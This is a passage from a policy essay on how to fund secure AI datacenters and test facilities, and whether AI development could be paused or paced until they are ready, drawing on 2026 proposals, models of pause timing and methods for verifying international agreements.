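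These figures are uncertain. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, describes several inputs as guesses, and says the same exercise on another day could have put the shortest timelines first. The division between money and people is better supported, because it follows from how long projects take to grow. It also suits the facilities, since security engineers can improve today's systems within months, but a large construction budget can't buy a finished SL5 site by 2027.

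The advice also conflicts less with Cotton-Barratt's than it seems to, because the early period in the 2015 paper ran until 2035 and so includes Forethought's medium scenario.

Funders preparing for 2035 could also invest their money now and spend it later. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Resources growing at those rates would multiply by two to six over eight years. But even a larger fund couldn't start a facility in 2034 and have it ready by 2035 if it takes five years to build, so funders still have to pay for the slow preparatory work with today's money.

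### Does a five-year project keep most of its value?

Ord argues that people give up on long projects too easily. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. Ord guesses that a project taking five to ten years would remain the best choice about half the time, because someone's best option is often several times better than the next.

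For a facility, 80 percent is closer to an upper limit. The next table changes one assumption at a time. It uses Ord's forecast and assumes the facility is needed when transformative AI arrives.

| Assumption | Share of value kept |
|---|---|
| The facility opens in 2031 and is useful whenever the need comes after that | 80% |
| It opens two years late | About 70% |
| The harm would be three times as great if the need came before 2031 | 57% |
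| It is out of date by 2038, and nobody refits it | 30% |

The last row is so low because half of Ord's probability lies after 2038. An SL5 datacenter may do worse than the table suggests because companies will probably need it sooner, and a test site may do better because it is still useful if it opens late.

Ord's argument still holds in a weaker form. If a facility keeps 80 percent of its value, the loss it could prevent must be at least 1.25 times its cost; if it keeps 30 percent, the loss must be at least 3.3 times its cost. For someone who thinks a stolen model would do ten times as much damage as the facility costs, the facility meets either threshold. But a facility with a modest payoff could pass Ord's test and still fall short of these higher thresholds.

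### Why companies spend too little

Suppose a security measure costs an AI company $3 billion and cuts the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. A theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $95 billion. On average, the measure saves the company only $0.5 billion, so the company won't pay for it, even though it saves society as a whole $10 billion. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a flaw in an AI system for use in a future war, which doesn't hurt the company's profits until the war comes.

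Competition makes this worse. IFP argues that a company that paid for protection against the best state hackers would risk falling behind rivals that didn't. On the other side, Mitch and colleagues point out that leading developers are rich, have skilled staff and want to protect their own inventions, and that several have published security plans. But they add that former employees have described a lax approach to security, driven by a wish not to slow down.

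The companies now acknowledge the problem in their own policies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research, but says the whole field must adopt it. For models that greatly help cyberattacks, it recommends only a strengthened SL2, partly because more security would slow innovation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends about SL4 once AI can replace the company's researchers, but says Anthropic can't commit to this alone. When Anthropic (2026) announced the policy change in February, it wrote that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. Both companies recommend a level below SL5, which Thiergart and colleagues designed for developers at about the same stage.

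One company's effort achieves little by itself. Suppose three companies have equally powerful models, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of having its model stolen. Strong security cuts a company's chance to 3 percent.

| Companies with strong security | Chance that a thief gets at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| One | 52% |
| Two | 34% |
| All three | 9% |

The first company to pay lowers the overall risk by about 13 points, and the last lowers it by 25. This is the opposite of the diminishing returns in Cotton-Barratt's models, so a funder who secures only one company may get little for the money.

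Making companies pay can also discourage honesty. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes one justification for Anthropic's change of policy. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. The company would have less reason to hold back if a government paid part of the cost.

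### Why officials spend too little

For officials, the problem is that unused preparation looks like waste. Cotton-Barratt points out that if someone prepares for an event with a 1 percent chance and it doesn't happen, people will usually conclude that the chance was practically zero. Few people want to spend years on work that will probably look foolish. People also tend to care more about near and concrete dangers, which pushes the other way, but Cotton-Barratt thinks the fear of looking foolish is probably stronger.

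Expert disagreement about timelines also gives officials an excuse to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, and Ord expects some ministers to do so. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Officials can put off strict rules for decades, as they did with American electricity. After a 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States, the industry created voluntary reliability measures. Mitch and colleagues report that mandatory standards came only after an even larger blackout in 2003. Rules can also lapse, as when legal authority for the federal security standards at high-risk chemical plants expired in 2023, leaving the responsible agency unable to enforce them. A company planning a datacenter to last 20 years would have reason to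 doubt that a security mandate will last as long as the building.

Officials could protect themselves somewhat by publishing their reasoning in advance. A minister who wrote in 2026 that there was a 20 percent chance of needing a test site by 2030 could later cite that estimate to defend the decision.

### Four ways to pay

| Method | Who pays | What it fixes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public funding | Taxpayers | Companies ignore harm to others | Taxpayers lose the money if the project fails |
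| Mandate | Companies and their customers | Rivals gain by skipping security | Needs a settled standard and usually a new law |
| Shared facility | Its users, perhaps with public help | Each company would otherwise build its own | One site becomes a target for every spy |
| Advance purchase commitment | The buyer, on delivery | Builders fear that nobody will buy | Builders must raise the money first |

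Public funding suits facilities with no commercial customer, such as government test sites and SL5 prototypes. Nevo argues that a highly secure datacenter is unlikely to exist without government support. A private site may need public money for only part of its cost. In the earlier example, a subsidy of a little over $2.5 billion would persuade the company to buy the $3 billion measure.

IFP proposes that the government give AI companies faster permits and help with financing power plants in return for commitments to stronger security. Cheap electricity alone would be a poor incentive because, by IFP's figures, power costs only about 5 percent as much per year as the datacenter and its chips. Opening sooner would be worth more. On the same figures, a $30 billion site would draw very roughly 800 megawatts. If the Carnegie Endowment's estimate of what a year's delay costs a smaller site scales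 up in proportion, opening a year sooner would be worth about $4 billion. That would more than cover security that added 10 percent, or $3 billion, to the price, unless the security work itself delayed the opening by a year.

A mandate slows every company it covers, so none of them can get ahead by skipping security. It doesn't bind foreign rivals, though, and Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could shut smaller companies out of the market. They also describe a softer version, in which only developers that meet a security standard can sell to the federal government. This would burden the industry less, but the government couldn't make the standard too strict, because companies could refuse to sell to it. An industry-run certificate, like the one payment card companies use, would be weaker still. Since one unprotected developer can undo much of the others' work, a mandate looks necessary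 eventually, but it would be premature while the SL5 standard is still a draft.

Sharing is easiest at the design stage, as in the Institute for Security and Technology's project on SL5, whose standard and prototypes all AI companies could use. Sharing a finished site is harder because competitors would be working in the same place. Anthropic's policy suggests that developers under a credible common safety regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their model weights, which would partly solve this problem.

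An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet if it meets a stated standard by a stated date. If a builder would spend $3 billion and has a 60 percent chance of success, the buyer has to promise at least $5 billion. On average, the buyer then pays the same $3 billion it would have paid up front, plus the extra return investors demand for taking the risk. In exchange for that extra return, the buyer pays nothing if the project fails, and the builder has a reason to abandon a bad design. As with vaccine factories, the contract should specify how much capacity must be ready and by when.

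Advance purchase commitments seem best suited to chips. A chipmaker has little reason to add features that only a few customers might want, but AI companies and governments could jointly promise, before the design is final, to buy a large number of chips with the required protections. Such commitments suit research prototypes less well, because nobody can yet specify precisely enough what the builder must deliver.

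### Would secure facilities make things worse?

Some of the money could do harm. If a company or government believed its models were safe from theft, it might train more dangerous ones sooner, and a rival state might see a guarded national datacenter as the start of a race. Weak security can also intensify a race, because a thief who catches up leaves the leader less time for caution. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

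Nevo responds to the related worry that security would hold back American AI by proposing to develop the tools and keep them available, which "does not, in and of itself, slow down AI progress". Government agencies or companies could use them later, voluntarily or because a law required it. This is a good answer to companies that fear an immediate burden. It is less reassuring to someone who fears a race, because having the tools available wouldn't slow one. The owners of a finished site would also be under pressure to use it, since they would have spent billions of dollars on it, and they would decide which models to train there.

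Secrecy is a more direct drawback. Under the SL5 draft, staff with the most sensitive access accept restrictions that continue after they leave their jobs. These restrictions and the vetting rules would hinder spies, but they could also keep out independent researchers and make it harder for employees to report wrongdoing. A narrower version of the draft's building rules would guard only against the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, without the extra measures against sabotage and the theft of research methods. It would offer less protection but might let outsiders learn more about what a company was doing.

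Nevo's reply does not address the concentration of power. A facility that keeps everyone else away from a powerful model increases the power of whoever controls it. A Forethought researcher guessed that if the United States gained a decisive lead in AI, the chance of a coup there would be about 22 percent with automation in 2027, 10 percent in 2035 and 7 percent in 2045. If this pattern is right, owners could most easily abuse a secure site in early scenarios, which is also when people most want one.

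Some safeguards can be part of the design. The SL5 draft requires two people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models. Anthropic recommends controls that bind every insider, including a company's chief executive, once AI can automate research. Such controls make it hard for one person to misuse a model but do little against a leadership that acts together. To guard against that, a funder could require independent inspectors with permanent access, a protected way for staff to report abuse, and control divided among bodies that don't answer to the same person. The funder should demand these conditions before paying, because a government or company with a working site has little reason to accept them.

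## Could AI development wait until the facilities are ready?

AI development could probably wait a few months for a nearly finished facility, but the slowest facilities take years to build, and nobody has arranged a wait that long. The waits that AI companies adopted or proposed in late 2026 last between two weeks and three months. A much longer wait would probably need an agreement with China, and reliable equipment for checking compliance could take a few years to develop.

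Companies and governments can partly choose when the facilities will be needed. A company can decline to train a model it can't protect, and a government can hold back a model nobody has tested. Each month they wait makes the facilities one month less late. If a government had four years of work left and two years of warning, its facilities would be ready in time only if developers waited two years. A company that needed six months to switch on SL5 and had three months of warning would have to wait only three months.

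Companies and governments both held models back in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that American officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another model. Anthropic then postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

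### The 2026 proposals

On July 28, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", partly to develop security measures (quoted in Reece, 2026). Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

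In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In November, he outlined a law for frontier AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and independent evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. The law would let the government block training or release if the risk was unacceptable.

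The outline also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. During the wait, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and that this period could grow over time.

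Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these waits would buy:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

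These figures are medians of wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic's six-week training delay would gain only two or three days because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay's effect.

### What a 90-day wait could cover

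A 90-day wait could help with testing. Testers now get up to 30 days with a new American model under a voluntary order. In the earlier example, 90 days of access cut the number of chips a test site needed by three-quarters. But Amodei's waiting period limits only the use of a model for AI research. A company could presumably sell the model in the meantime, so officials who wanted to finish testing before the model went on sale would have to use the separate power to block its release.

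A short wait could also make up for a small delay at a site that is almost ready. On Kokotajlo's figures, a government that had prepared but still had two years of work left would finish about three months late. If AI development waited two months, that would close most of the gap. A government that started a four-year project with two years of warning would still finish 22 months late instead of 24.

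The waiting period does little to prevent theft, because it starts after the company has trained the model, and a spy could copy the weights on the first day. To protect the weights, a company has to delay training, as Anthropic did, and use the time to finish its security work. Six weeks is enough to restrict access or fix software, but not to shield a building or redesign a chip.

### Bostrom's case for a late pause

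The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that for many plausible assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The argument counts only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by curing disease and aging. If the only choice were between launching now and never, launching would increase life expectancy whenever

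(1 − chance that AI kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any chance below about 97 percent.

People can also wait for safer AI, but more of them will die from other causes in the meantime. In a simplified calculation, people with a remaining life expectancy of 40 years have a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. If launching AI today had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it lowered that chance by about 2 percentage points. In Bostrom's fuller model, the best delay is usually zero if the initial risk is low, and otherwise typically less than ten years. The best delay is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because people soon have little left to gain by waiting, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

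A delay of several years could therefore be reasonable even on these assumptions, if a secure facility reduced the risk enough. Bostrom leaves future generations out of this paper but notes that, on a view that includes them, even very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk of extinction.

A late pause would begin when the dangerous model already exists. Its developer would have to protect the model from theft for the whole pause, so the secure datacenter would have to open before the pause began. Bostrom's plan therefore makes early construction more urgent.

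### Should a pause come early or late?

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives an exact condition for the timing. In the model, a company divides its growing computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Running the current model is dangerous, and so is training a stronger one. A pause removes only the second danger, but safety research continues and makes every later model less dangerous. For a short pause,

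value of a month's pause = share of later danger removed × danger still ahead − danger of standing still.

A later pause is better than an earlier one of the same length if

extra protection after the later date > protection lost between the two dates + extra danger during the later pause.

Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and early safety knowledge may become obsolete. Both would favor a later pause. The next table shows the best time to start a 12-month pause in Gan's main scenario, in which development without a pause would take 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

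| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9 | 30% | 27% |

A much later pause is best only when both conditions hold, and even then it gains three percentage points. Pausing too late is worse, because three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

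Gan also asks whether a regulator can promise to keep the danger below about 5 percent a month without delaying any milestone by more than 12 months, the time a rival would need to catch up. A pause that starts after the danger has passed the limit is too late to keep that promise. If the company returned to its usual level of safety research afterward, even an immediate pause would have to last about 17 months, or 36 in the case in the table's last row. A 12-month pause can work if the company then puts all its spare computing into safety research and serves no customers until month 30. Even then, safety research must be at least 69 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

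The inputs are judgments, mostly from the AI Futures Project, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, far below 75 percent. The timing results also depend on the assumptions that companies obey the rules, that development follows the same path after the pause, and that the danger ends once AI surpasses top experts.

The model doesn't account for construction or theft. Three months of safety research gives some protection, but three months of work on a site that takes a year to build gives almost none. A pause for construction therefore has to last until the site opens. It should start just before the company trains the first AI model that needs the site, because an earlier pause may prove unnecessary and a later one leaves a dangerous model exposed to theft.

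A pause may also delay later milestones by less than its own length. In the scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that resumed at full speed would move through later milestones faster than it would have without the pause. There would be less warning before those milestones, and the site might need more power than its designers had planned.

### What a pause itself needs

Bostrom and Gan both count on safety research during a pause, and some of that research requires running the model. A developer would therefore need at least a small secure facility before it could pause safely. If it only had to store the model, it could keep the weights on encrypted disks in a vault.

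Countries would also need a way to catch cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, three of which rely on people and three on hardware. The next table groups them and adds inspections and shutdown.

| Method | When it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying | With little preparation | Cheats may be loyal or lie well |
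| Inspections of datacenters | Now | They take a lot of labor and cannot be continuous |
| Devices that monitor chips' data traffic or power use | After more research, manufacturing and trials | Cheats could probably evade today's designs |
| Security features inside AI chips | After more research and adoption by chipmakers | Countries may have to replace insecure chips |
| Turning the chips off | Once inspectors have access to the chips | It also stops useful work |

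*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as ready to use, but cites a finding that the most demanding audits are not yet feasible. Rules about research are especially hard to check. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor virtually all relevant chip clusters to be highly confident that nobody was using AI for banned research.

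If nobody trusts the monitoring, countries could turn their chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that they are off. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats complete shutdown as the reliable fallback, provided every chip is in a controlled facility. But *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a shutdown would make restraint much more expensive, because countries would lose the economic benefits of running AI. Monitoring equipment would let permitted work continue.

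*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a government that made verification a priority could have minimal versions within months and more robust ones in a few years. A secure datacenter might take about as long as the robust versions. Suppose work on both began in 2027, with verification ready in 2030 and the datacenter in 2031. A one-year pause could cover the gap if the datacenter were needed in 2030, but if it were needed in 2029, countries would have neither the datacenter nor a reliable way to verify a pause.

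Verification is therefore among the slow projects that should start early. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a dedicated program at an American national laboratory to preserve the option of an international delay. The July letter called for similar preparation.

### The case against relying on delay

A company that waits alone may lose its lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown may be necessary but that no single company can risk one. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

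A leading country could wait somewhat longer than the length of its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival that is six months behind and gets most of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the rival has less to learn from and takes 12 months to catch up. But theft of the leader's weights could end the lead at once, so weak security shortens the time a country can pause before its rival catches up.

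An agreement could last longer, though perhaps not long enough to build the facilities. In the same model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheated could catch up faster and its rival would have less time to respond. The agreement remains worthwhile to both sides for about 19 months. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start, while halving it extends the period to 32 months, which is still shorter than a four-year construction project. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

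Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Lifland replies that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, seek an agreement with China, and resume slowly only if China insisted on racing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) also calls the 14-day wait far too short, since it would total only 84 days over the six generations of models Häggström assumes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, however, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China. This supports a wait of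 months better than a wait of years.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks the companies have selfish motives. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he had argued in September that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic's training delay shows that this is partly true. But a company's voluntary delay is limited by how far it is willing to fall behind, whereas a legally required delay slows its American rivals too.

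Opponents of regulation aren't the only people suspicious of the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself.

The charge of capture fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Mandatory audits could take a larger share of a new company's budget than of Anthropic's. But a waiting period could help competitors catch up, because it holds back the company with the strongest model. Amodei also opposes using federal law to weaken companies' liability or to block most stricter state rules. Lawmakers could further reduce the risk of capture by exempting developers well behind the frontier and having an independent agency decide when each wait ends.
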